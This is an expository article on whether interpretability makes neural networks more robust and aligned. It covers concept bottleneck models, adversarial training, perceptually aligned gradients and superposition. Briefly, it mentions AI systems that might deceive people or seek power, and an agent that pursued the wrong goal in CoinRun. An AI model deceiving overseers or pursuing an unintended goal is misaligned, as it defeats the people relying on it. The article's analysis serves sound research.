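# Interpretability as a route to robust and aligned neural networks, and the problem of matching a model's concepts to their targets

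## What it means to read a network, and why that might make it safer

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand and predict how an AI model reaches its outputs. Most current AI systems, from photo classifiers to large language models, are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by an automatic training procedure. Anyone with access can inspect all of these numbers and still have little idea why the network gave a particular answer. Interpretability researchers try to explain such answers, partly in the hope that a network whose reasoning people can follow will fail less often and be easier to keep to its intended behaviour. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) credit that hope with driving the field's growth, but report mounting concern that the work has had little practical effect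 so far.

### From a photograph to an answer

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of a photograph's pixels, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The whole layer computes h = φ(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W the table of weights, b the constants and φ the non-linear function. The numbers in h are the layer's activations, which are the input to the next layer. A classifier's last layer gives one score for each possible answer.

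The weights start out random. A training program feeds in labelled examples and measures how far the outputs are from the labels. It then works backwards through the layers to find which way each weight should move to shrink the error, and moves them all slightly. It repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody writes a rule such as "a hooked bill counts towards seabird". Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, quotes Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

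Many different rules can fit the same examples, and training may settle on one that nobody wanted. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographed birds onto new backgrounds and trained a network to sort them into waterbirds, such as gulls, and landbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of landbirds have land (*Just Train Twice*, 2021). A person would want the network to go by wing and bill, but the background is nearly as good a guide in training. A network that relied on the background would misclassify a gull standing in a forest.

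Sagawa and colleagues' standard network got every training picture right. On new pictures it scored 97.3% on average, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Just 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land, so a network could rely heavily on the background and still make few errors in training.

The 97.3% score alone would have hidden the problem. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) stress in *Toward Transparent AI* that a good test score does not imply that the learned solution is adequate, because test sets rarely capture all the conditions a network will meet. Sagawa and colleagues could expose the weakness because they had pasted in the backgrounds themselves and knew to sort the results by background. For most networks, nobody has a list of likely problems to check. Looking inside would let people search for flaws without first deciding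 what to search for, which is probably the best reason to want a readable network.

### Built to be read, or read afterwards

Some models, such as short decision trees and formulas that add up a few weighted quantities, are interpretable by design. The alternative is to train an ordinary network and explain it afterwards, which is called post-hoc interpretability. A saliency map, for instance, colours the pixels that most affected the answer. Mechanistic interpretability goes further and aims to reverse-engineer the steps of the computation. Most interpretability work on large language models is post hoc, and researchers still disagree about how readable these models are.

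Neither route makes a model readable to everyone. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines interpretability as agreement between the model's inference and the user's, so interpretability depends on the user and comes in degrees.

An explanation can also be convincing and wrong. Suppose a saliency map highlights the bill in an image of a gull. Most people would find that reassuring, but if the network relied on the water, the explanation is plausible but not faithful. A faithful explanation describes the computation the model actually performs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst combination, for example when a judge relies on an explanation of a program that predicts reoffending.

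Being useful does not make an explanation accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever a text model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works.

A better check is to paint over the bill, then over the water, and see which change flips the answer. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) applies the same standard inside the network. It treats saliency maps and written rationales as useful clues that need causal tests before they count as mechanistic explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is also a claim that someone has to verify. They don't expect any explanation to be faithful in every case, because an explanation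 simplifies the computation and so loses some of it. In practice, it needs to be faithful enough for the use at hand.

### A bird classifier that answers through concepts

The concept bottleneck model is the best-known design for making a deep network readable. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues studied it on bird photographs and knee x-rays in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). A concept is a property a person can name, such as "hooked bill". One part of the model, g, turns the image x into a score for each concept. Another part, f, computes the answer from those scores alone, so the output is f(g(x)). Their bird model had 112 concepts, including wing colours and beak shapes, and f was a single linear layer that chose among 200 species.

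A version with three concepts and invented numbers shows the mechanics. The photograph is of a gull standing in front of bamboo.

| Concept | Score from g | Weight in f | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long narrow wings | 0.9 | +2.0 | +1.8 |
| Hooked bill | 0.8 | +1.5 | +1.2 |
| Cone-shaped bill | 0.1 | −3.0 | −0.3 |
| Constant | | | −1.0 |
| Total | | | +1.7 |

The total, s = 1.7, includes no separate term for the bamboo. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−s), converts this total into a probability of 0.85 that the bird is a waterbird.

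Suppose a leaf hides part of the head, and g scores the hooked bill at 0.2 and the cone-shaped bill at 0.9. The total drops to −1.6 and the probability to 0.17, so the model predicts "landbird". A person who can make out the bill can overwrite the two scores with 1 and 0, which raises the total to 2.3 and the probability to 0.91. Koh and colleagues call this a test-time intervention. On the x-rays, where the model grades arthritis from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

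Training such a model requires labels for both the concepts and the answers. Developers can train g and f separately, with f learning from the true concept values, or train g first and then fit f to its predictions. They can also train both together on the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts, where λ is a number they choose. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary network. On the birds, the jointly trained model got about 3% of its concepts wrong. It misidentified the species 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for a standard network, a modest loss of accuracy in exchange for a readable last step.

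Only the last step is readable, though, because the part that turns pixels into "hooked bill, 0.8" is a deep network as opaque as any other. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that predicting each concept from its own internal variable does not by itself keep other information out of that variable. If the bill score is slightly higher whenever there is water in the picture, the background still affects the final sum. Researchers call this concept leakage.

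### Which robustness, which alignment

A model is robust if it keeps behaving correctly when its inputs change, so a claim of robustness is vague unless it specifies the change. Adversarial robustness concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make the model get them wrong, such as an image of a gull with a few pixel values changed. Corruption robustness concerns accidental damage to inputs, such as blur, fog or sensor noise. Robustness to distribution shift concerns a change in the kind of input the model meets, such as when waterbirds begin to appear in forests. The 60.0% on the worst group is a failure under distribution shift and doesn't show how well the same network would handle fog. Orgad and colleagues list adversarial brittleness among the failures that persist or even worsen as models grow.

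"Alignment" also has two meanings. Behavioural alignment means that a model does what people intend it to do, including in new situations. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) use the word in this sense in *AI Alignment*, and count robustness and interpretability among the field's four objectives. In one of their examples, an agent learned to play CoinRun, a game in which it was supposed to collect a coin. When testers moved the coin, the agent could still play well, but it often pursued the wrong goal, ignoring the coin and running to the end of the level.

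Concept alignment, which has several formal definitions, is a match between a model's internal concepts and their targets, so that the same name has the same meaning. The targets are the things in the world or the human concepts that the model's concepts should track. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that a machine needs this match before it can learn what people value. They describe a woman who prefers a bakery but buys her coffee at a fast-food place because she doesn't realise that the building in front of the bakery is unlocked. An observer who assumes she knows this will conclude that she likes fast food. In their maze simulations, a program that inferred only preferences confidently made this mistake, while one that also inferred what the walker had noticed got the preference right.

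Matching concepts to their names is a prerequisite for the behaviour we intend, but doesn't guarantee that behaviour. Suppose we add a fourth concept to the toy bird classifier, "water in the background", which g detects perfectly and f weights at +4. A sparrow beside a lake scores 0.1 for the wings, 0.1 for the hooked bill and 0.9 for the cone-shaped bill. Its total is −3.35 without the water concept and +0.65 with it, so the model misclassifies it as a waterbird even though every concept matches its name.

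A model can also be behaviourally aligned when its concepts don't match their names. Suppose the score named "hooked bill" tracks the wings, the score named "long narrow wings" tracks the bill, and the weights on the two scores are swapped to match. The model's answers stay the same in every situation, so its behavioural alignment is unchanged. But a person who corrects the "hooked bill" score now changes the model's record of the wings.

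Koh and colleagues saw a less clear-cut version of this in one x-ray model, which they had trained with a small λ so that the grade counted far more than the concepts. Its concepts were poorly aligned, and replacing them with the true values made its grades slightly worse. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) points out that feedback on a system's behaviour alone cannot ensure that its internal symbols acquire their intended meanings.

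### Tools for networks that nobody built to be read

An ordinary network has no layer of named concepts, so researchers have to find the concepts themselves. They can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property such as "hooked bill" from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, and Koh and colleagues give this as a reason to build the concepts in from the start.

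Single neurons are hard to read because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent the first network's activations using a few features at a time from a large dictionary. People or other models can then try to name those features.

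These tools can mislead. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) caution in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a feature may fit its description well without being one the network uses. The tools can also miss features that are there. In the experiments of *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), probes did worse as more features overlapped, although a search given the true dictionary recovered the features almost perfectly. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

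### The argument for safety

The stakes are low for a bird classifier, but Amodei worries about systems that might deceive people or seek power. He argues that nobody can rule out such behaviour without seeing the mechanisms, and that questioning a system is a poor way to detect deceit. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) add in *Interpretability as Alignment* that the usual training on human feedback improves a model's outputs but leaves its internal logic unexamined. Orgad and colleagues go furthest, arguing that nobody can fully establish alignment without interpretability because alignment concerns what a model optimises for.

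Spelled out, the case for interpretability as a route to safer networks runs like this:

1. The reading is faithful, and it covers what matters for the behaviour in question.
2. The concepts that people read in the model match their names.
3. Reasoning through such concepts holds up on new inputs.
4. People can find what is wrong inside the model and correct it.
5. So interpretability supports robustness and behavioural alignment.

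Each of the four premises can fail while the others hold. A probe may detect the bill perfectly in a network that bases its answer on the water, so the probe misses what determines the output. A bottleneck model may show its full calculation while its "hooked bill" score tracks something other than hooked bills. Fog can make the scores wrong even when every concept is named correctly. And an engineer may be certain that a network relies on the background but be unable to remove that reliance without damaging the rest of the network.

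A network can also be made more robust without reading it. Sagawa and colleagues raised accuracy on the worst group to between 84% and 86% by training the network to do well on whichever group it handled worst and stopping it from fitting the training pictures perfectly. But their method needed a label for the background of every training picture, so somebody first had to suspect that the network was relying on the background.

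## Does interpretability produce robustness, or robustness interpretability?

### The argument from human vision

People recognise a gull by its outline, wings and bill. An adversarial example can leave all of these intact and still fool an ordinary network, which suggests that the network was using something else. If so, a network that used the features people use should be about as hard to fool as people are. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reason that people can describe what would have to change in a picture to change their answer, and that other changes don't affect it.

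*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments as support for the idea that human-like concepts protect a network. In those experiments, networks that engineers had made robust to adversarial examples had more readable saliency maps. But the engineers changed the robustness and then observed the readability. To support the argument, researchers would have to make a network readable first and then attack it.

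People's robustness is also hard to judge. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, describe an adversarial perturbation as a change that does not affect human recognition, which makes people robust by definition. Attackers also usually compute the perturbation from the network's weights, which nobody can do for a brain. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) mentions findings suggesting that human perception may be vulnerable to some attacks too.

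Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, showed 11 people images of digits that they had altered to fool various networks. When the target was an ordinary network, people chose the attacker's digit as the most plausible reading for 40% of the photographed house numbers, but for only 2% of the handwritten digits. This shows that human vision has its own limits, which depend on the images, but it doesn't show that imperceptible changes fool people, because some of the changes were large.

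### Training against the worst case

The standard way to harden a network is adversarial training, in which the training program attacks the network at every step and trains it on the results. Ordinary training minimises the average loss L, a number that measures how wrong the answers are. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

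Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a picture, y for its label and δ for the attacker's change. E denotes the average over the training data. The budget ε limits the size of the change, measured as the largest change to any single pixel value under the L∞ norm, and as the square root of the sum of the squared changes under the L2 norm. A common L∞ budget is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

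Nobody can find the exact maximum for a deep network, so the program approximates it with a method called projected gradient descent:

1. Add a small random change to the picture.
2. Compute the input gradient, which gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose.
3. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Trim the total change back to the budget, and repeat from step 2 several times.
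5. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered picture, keeping the original label.

An input gradient has one number per pixel value, so people can view it as a picture. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) did this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* for networks trained on handwritten digits and on photographs. The gradients of standard networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed the edges of objects. Researchers now call gradients like those of the adversarially trained networks perceptually aligned. When Tsipras and colleagues allowed attacks to change the images much more, the adversarial examples for standard networks looked like grainy copies of the originals, but those for robust networks often looked like members of another class.

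A simple model from the same work shows how this could happen. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and one input, also +1 or −1, matches it 95% of the time. Another 10,000 inputs are noise with a standard deviation of 1, each shifted by 0.03 towards the label. Their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it falls on the correct side of zero 99.9% of the time, and a standard classifier will rely on it. An attacker who can shift every input by 0.06 can move the average from 0.03 on the correct side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side, which cuts accuracy to 0.1%. The same shift barely affects the first input, so a classifier that uses only that input remains 95% accurate.

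The gradient of a linear score is its list of weights. The standard classifier spreads its weights thinly over 10,000 inputs, so its gradient would look like static if drawn as a picture. The robust classifier puts all its weight on the one input that means something by itself. Robustness requires giving up some ordinary accuracy here, because Tsipras and colleagues prove that for data of this kind any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy gets at most 19% under attack. They suggest that real networks may sometimes beat people on image benchmarks by using such fragile cues, which people ignore.

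The effect also occurs without adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it in classifiers made robust by randomised smoothing, which takes a vote among the classifier's predictions for many noisy copies of an image. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) extends the finding to models that label every pixel of an image.

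Most of this evidence consists of people looking at gradients and finding them recognisable. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) instead measures how well the main directions in which natural images vary match the directions that matter to a model. The match was no better than chance for standard models and only slightly better for the most robust ones. Robust networks may therefore have gradients that are easier for people to recognise without processing images much like people do.

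### Useful features that people cannot see

The argument from human vision assumes that ordinary networks use features people don't. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average E[y·f(x)] is positive, so that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker picks the worst change δ for each picture. Useful features that fail this second test are non-robust, and ordinary training rewards them as much as robust ones.

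In their best-known experiment, they took a picture of, say, a dog, altered it imperceptibly until a standard network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this to a whole training set, choosing the new classes at random, so the labels looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The new network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

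In a stricter version, every class had a fixed wrong label. All the dogs were labeled "cat", for example, so the features a person could see were matched with the wrong class. The new network still classified 43.7% of ordinary pictures correctly. It could only have learned to do so from the imperceptible changes, so those changes must contain patterns that pictures of real cats also have.

They also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training pictures to contain mainly the features a robust network used. Ordinary training on these pictures, without any attacks, produced a network with good accuracy under attack.

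This makes standard networks hard to explain. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, its explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. If someone smooths a saliency map until only the bill stands out, the map may hide part of what determined the answer. Ross and Doshi-Velez had made a similar complaint about smoothing two years earlier.

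They acknowledge that their account does not cover every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights and use no real pattern in the data. Restricting a network to human features might not remove these bugs. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small patterns that occur together with visible ones, and so may be more interpretable than they look. The relabelling experiment is still strong evidence that ordinary networks can learn from patterns people don't notice, but it doesn't show whether making a network interpretable would stop it from using them.

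### Making the gradients readable first

Ross and Doshi-Velez came closer to testing that. They hypothesised that a network with smooth input gradients would be both easier to interpret and harder to fool, and trained networks to minimise

H(y, ŷ) + λ‖∇ₓH(y, ŷ)‖²

where H is the usual classification loss for the prediction ŷ, ∇ₓH is its input gradient and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is input-gradient regularisation, an idea that dates from 1992.

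On three sets of digit and letter images, the regularised networks resisted adversarial examples made to fool other networks, and when the changes were large they generally did so better than adversarially trained networks. But they seemed vulnerable to attacks computed on the regularised networks themselves. Combining the two defences worked best. The regularised networks' gradients also looked smoother and were easier to interpret visually. On handwritten digits, images that fooled a regularised network also fooled people 16.4% of the time, against 2.0% for an ordinary network, so its mistakes were more like human ones. With 11 participants, the differences in how reasonable people found the mistakes fell just short of statistical significance.

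These results don't show that readability caused the robustness. For a small change δ, the loss at x + δ is approximately L(x) + δ·∇ₓL, so the worst change of length ε raises the loss by about ε‖∇ₓL‖. Penalising the size of the gradient is therefore close to penalising the adversarial loss. The penalty doesn't depend on what people recognise, so the readable gradients may be a side effect.

Ganz and colleagues designed a cleaner test. Their loss leaves the size of the gradient alone and rewards only its direction:

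L(x, y) + λ Σₜ [1 − cos(∇ₓfₜ(x), g(x, t))]

Here fₜ is the network's score for class t, and g(x, t) is the direction in which the picture should change to look more like that class. The cosine is 1 when the two directions agree. Training uses no attacked pictures. The best version takes g from a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, by comparing the model's output with and without the class as input. In a cruder version, g points from the current picture to one arbitrary training picture of class t.

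The table gives their accuracies on CIFAR-10 for a common type of image network.

| Training method | Unaltered pictures | L2 attack, ε = 0.5 | L∞ attack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradients towards one picture per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
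| Adversarial training, L∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Training the gradients raised accuracy under the L2 attack from zero to nearly the level of adversarial training. On a vision transformer, a different type of network, it reached 61.0%, compared with 43.0% for adversarial training. Increasing λ made the gradients more recognisable and the network more robust. This is the best evidence that readable gradients can lead to robustness.

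The second row of the table is a reason for doubt, because one arbitrary photograph of a frog provides most of the gain against the L2 attack, even though it is not the human concept of a frog. A gradient that always points from x towards a fixed picture r has the same direction as the gradient of −½‖x − r‖², which scores how close x is to the template r. Training for such gradients pushes the network towards smooth template matching, and smoothness by itself limits how much a small change in the input can change the output.

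*DeepDefense* (2025), a later method, supports the same point. It trains gradients to align with a network's inputs, layer by layer, and proves that changes perpendicular to the input then leave the loss unchanged, to a first approximation. The proof is purely geometric and does not require anything in the network to be recognisable to a person.

Readable gradients can also occur without much robustness. The networks in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020), adversarially trained with a very small perturbation budget, had recognisable gradients and nearly normal accuracy but not high robustness. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) recounts a more extreme 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret, who showed that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same quantity to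 every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that quantity varies with the picture and so changes each score's gradient. The gradient of a single score can therefore look convincing while the network's predictions remain just as fragile.

All these methods adjust gradients, which show only how a network responds near one picture. Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, tried to make the whole computation readable. They trained a network one layer at a time, showed a user what each neuron responded to, and kept only the neurons the user found meaningful. They report that the network resisted adversarial attacks better. Their experiment intervenes on interpretability more directly than the others, but the procedure also penalised large activations and made the neurons less alike, and either change could affect robustness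 by itself.

### One cause for both

Robustness and readable gradients may go together because something else produces both. Natural photographs are a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels. A change to a photograph can stay within this part, producing another plausible picture, or leave it, adding noise that no camera produces. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) proposes that robustness specifically to the second kind of change matters. A network that ignores such noise is harder to attack with it. Its gradient also contains little noise, because a gradient shows only what the network responds to, so what remains looks like part of a picture.

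Unlike a simple link between robustness and readability, this explanation predicts that a network that is too robust will start ignoring meaningful changes as well, and that its gradients will get worse. As predicted, in experiments on CIFAR-10, the perceptual similarity between the gradients and an independent estimate of what they should look like rose with robustness up to an intermediate level and then fell. On a larger set of photographs, excessively robust networks lost both accuracy and alignment.

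Recognisable gradients reduce privacy. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that more adversarially robust models leak more private data to attackers who try to reconstruct it. The gradients those attackers use generally have more recognisable structure in robust models.

### Features that share the same neurons

Superposition is another candidate for a common cause. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that it may even be the main reason adversarial examples exist. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the formula for the reading that a network gets for feature j:

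vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j

Here h is the vector of activations, aᵢ is the strength of feature i, and vᵢ is the direction that represents it, a vector of length 1. The sum is interference from the other features. It disappears if all the directions are at right angles to each other, which is impossible with more features than dimensions.

Suppose a network has two neurons and three features. "Hooked bill" has the direction (1, 0), "bamboo" (0.5, 0.87) and "ripples" (0.5, −0.87), and the network ignores any reading below 0.3. A picture with bamboo at strength 0.4 produces a bill reading of 0.2, which the network ignores. If an attacker adds ripples at the same strength, the second coordinates cancel and the activations become (0.4, 0), so the bill reading is 0.4 although there is no bill. The bamboo and ripples readings are only 0.2 each, so the network detects only a hooked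 bill.

Bamboo and ripples rarely occur together, so the arrangement works well on natural pictures. In a large network, an attacker can add a little of many unrelated features that all overlap with the target. This would explain why adversarial changes look like noise. It would also explain why robust networks are easier to interpret, since less overlap gives an attacker fewer features to exploit and leaves fewer neurons that respond to several things.

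Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 neurons. They controlled how much the features overlapped by varying how rarely each one occurred. Vulnerability rose with overlap, apart from a dip where the network arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the overlap, and in the example they examined, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one. So in these small networks, overlap and robustness each affected the other.

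For a real image classifier, they could test only how robustness affects superposition, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in such a network. They trained sparse autoencoders on versions of the classifier with different levels of adversarial training. The more robust the version, the more accurately the autoencoder could reconstruct its activations from the same number of active features. They take this as a sign of less superposition, but reconstruction error is only an indirect measure of it.

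Stevinson and colleagues tested whether attacks exploit overlap as the formula predicts. In a small linear network that squeezed 6 classes into 2 dimensions, the attacks had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the predicted best change. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the similarity was 0.92. These results are limited evidence, because the best attack on any linear network follows from its weights in the same way, with or without superposition.

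Their result on transfer is more informative. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, and in these small networks the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature arrangements became more similar. Attacks on larger image classifiers also had the predicted structure. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. This fits the evidence better than the claim that superposition is the main cause.

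### Small changes and new surroundings

A network trained to resist adversarial examples may do worse under distribution shift. In the waterbird pictures, an attacker who can make only small changes to the pixels cannot turn a lake into a forest. The background is therefore a robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, and people can see it too. If adversarial training discourages the network from using the fine texture of feathers, the network may rely even more on the water.

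Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, report that earlier work found such a trade-off and investigate when it occurs. Their artificial data have a core feature that always goes with the label and a spurious one that usually does. They train one classifier, use it to perturb the data, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data.

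The second classifier relied more on the spurious feature when that feature was easier to distinguish than the core feature, and less when the core feature was easier. When the spurious correlation was only moderate, L∞ perturbations reduced reliance on the spurious feature across a broad range of conditions. Ordinary adversarial training on the same artificial data gave similar results. Whether adversarial training helps with distribution shift therefore depends on the data, and a developer may not know in advance which case applies.

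### Which way the dependence runs

There is stronger evidence that robustness produces interpretability than the reverse. Researchers have made networks robust by several methods and for different tasks, and have repeatedly found that the networks' gradients became more recognisable. Training networks to have recognisable gradients also improves adversarial robustness, but every method that succeeded also made the network smoother or simpler in some other way. None of these experiments changed a network's interpretability while keeping its sensitivity to small input changes fixed, which would be the decisive test.

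A common cause is probably the best explanation. A network that ignores changes irrelevant to natural pictures will resist many attacks and have cleaner gradients, whichever its designers were aiming for. But a recognisable gradient is only a small part of interpretability. It shows which pixels matter near one picture, but not what the network computes from them or whether a person could predict its next answer. Anyone who needs adversarial robustness should train and test for it directly. The training will probably make the gradients clearer too.

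## How robust are networks that reason through named concepts?

Concept bottleneck models allow a more direct test than gradients do. Engineers can build two otherwise identical networks, only one with a layer of named concepts, and compare how altered pictures affect them. An altered picture may change the model's answer, the concepts it reports, or both. Researchers who measured different changes reached conclusions that seem contradictory.

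### Fragile concepts, sturdier answers

Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, attacked the concepts by searching for imperceptible changes to a picture that alter them as much as possible without changing the model's answer. Such changes can exist because many combinations of scores lead to the same answer. In the three-concept example, lowering the "hooked bill" score from 0.8 to 0.1 reduces the total from 1.7 to 0.65. The model still answers "waterbird" but no longer detects a hooked bill.

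They tested handwritten digits, bird images labelled with 112 concepts, and knee x-rays, using 500 images from each and skipping those the model got wrong. When they trained the concept layer and the last layer together, attacks erased 66% of the targeted concepts on the birds and 62% on the x-rays, compared with 56% and 54% when they trained the concept layer first. They suspect that joint training makes concepts more likely to pick up spurious correlations with the answer. An ordinary attack, aimed only at the answer, erased 1% of the bird concepts. Adversarial training directed at the concept scores, combined with a mixed training schedule, cut the attacks' success rate to 23% on the birds and 1% on the x-rays.

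In *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) attacked the answer instead. They compared bottleneck models with a standard network with the same layers. On the birds, the standard network was the most accurate on unaltered pictures and under the weakest attacks. But at a budget of ε = 0.005, the bottleneck model trained on its concepts first was 10.7 points more accurate than the standard network and 9.0 points more accurate than the jointly trained bottleneck model. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this budget is little more than one of 255 brightness steps, so the attack is still weak.

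The advantage disappeared when all the models were adversarially trained. The standard network then beat the bottleneck models by about 9% on the bird images, and it was also more robust to attack strengths and types not used in training.

Rasheed and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument, in which they measure a model's vulnerability by the size of its input gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient of f(g(x)) is the product of the gradients of g and f, and they argue that this product is small because g discards irrelevant detail. But their standard network consists of the same two parts, so the chain rule applies to it too. Experiments are needed to show whether training g on concept labels makes it less sensitive.

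The two studies are compatible. Sinha and colleagues did not compare their models with a standard network, and Rasheed and colleagues measured only answer accuracy. A bottleneck's answers can be somewhat harder to change than a standard network's even if its concepts are easy to change. Both studies found that training the concepts first gave more robust results than training everything together.

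### Changing what a picture shows

Small changes to pixels have no meaning in themselves. Hanwei Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, wanted to compare them with changes to what a picture shows, and used an image generator as their measuring instrument. It works as follows:

1. The generator starts from a list of random numbers, the latent code z, and begins to turn it into a picture.
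2. Partway through, an encoder translates the generator's activations into concepts, with one number for "present" and one for "absent" for each concept. A decoder translates these back, and the generator finishes the picture.
3. For a geometric perturbation, the researchers add noise of length up to ε to z, which changes the picture smoothly.
4. For a semantic perturbation, they pick τ concepts at random and swap each one's two numbers, so that the generator draws, say, a bird with a different wing colour.
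5. A standard network and a concept bottleneck built on the same pretrained network both classify the result.

They did this for the 200 bird species, with 15 concepts, and for RIVAL-10, a set of photographs in ten everyday classes with 18 concepts. They kept only generated pictures on which the two classifiers initially agreed. The prediction flip rate is the share of pictures whose predicted class changes after the perturbation. These are some of the flip rates for the birds:

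| Change to the picture | Standard network | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Latent noise, ε = 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Latent noise, ε = 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| 1 concept swapped | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| 5 concepts swapped | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| 10 concepts swapped | 90.0% | 90.4% |

The bottleneck did slightly worse in all nine settings tested on the birds. With nine tests, there is a fair chance of finding a difference by luck. After a standard correction for this, only the difference for five swapped concepts remained statistically significant (p = 0.032). Even that result is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from five random subsets of 200 pictures that could overlap. On the everyday objects, neither model changed its answer on more than about 6% of pictures in any setting.

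The semantic flip rate measures sensitivity more than error, because a flipped prediction can be correct. Swapping five of the 15 concepts in a picture of a bird may turn it into a picture of another species, and a good classifier should then change its answer.

### Guarantees from a vote

Flip rates describe the changes that somebody happened to try. To get guarantees, Hanwei Zhang and colleagues turned to randomised smoothing and its vote over noisy copies. Let p_A be the probability of the winning class under the noise, p_B that of the runner-up, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The vote then cannot change for any perturbation shorter than the certified radius

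R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. With σ = 0.10, p_A = 0.90 and p_B = 0.05, the positions are 1.28 and −1.64, so R is about 0.15. Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, so the researchers estimated them from 1,000 noisy copies of each input and used cautious bounds.

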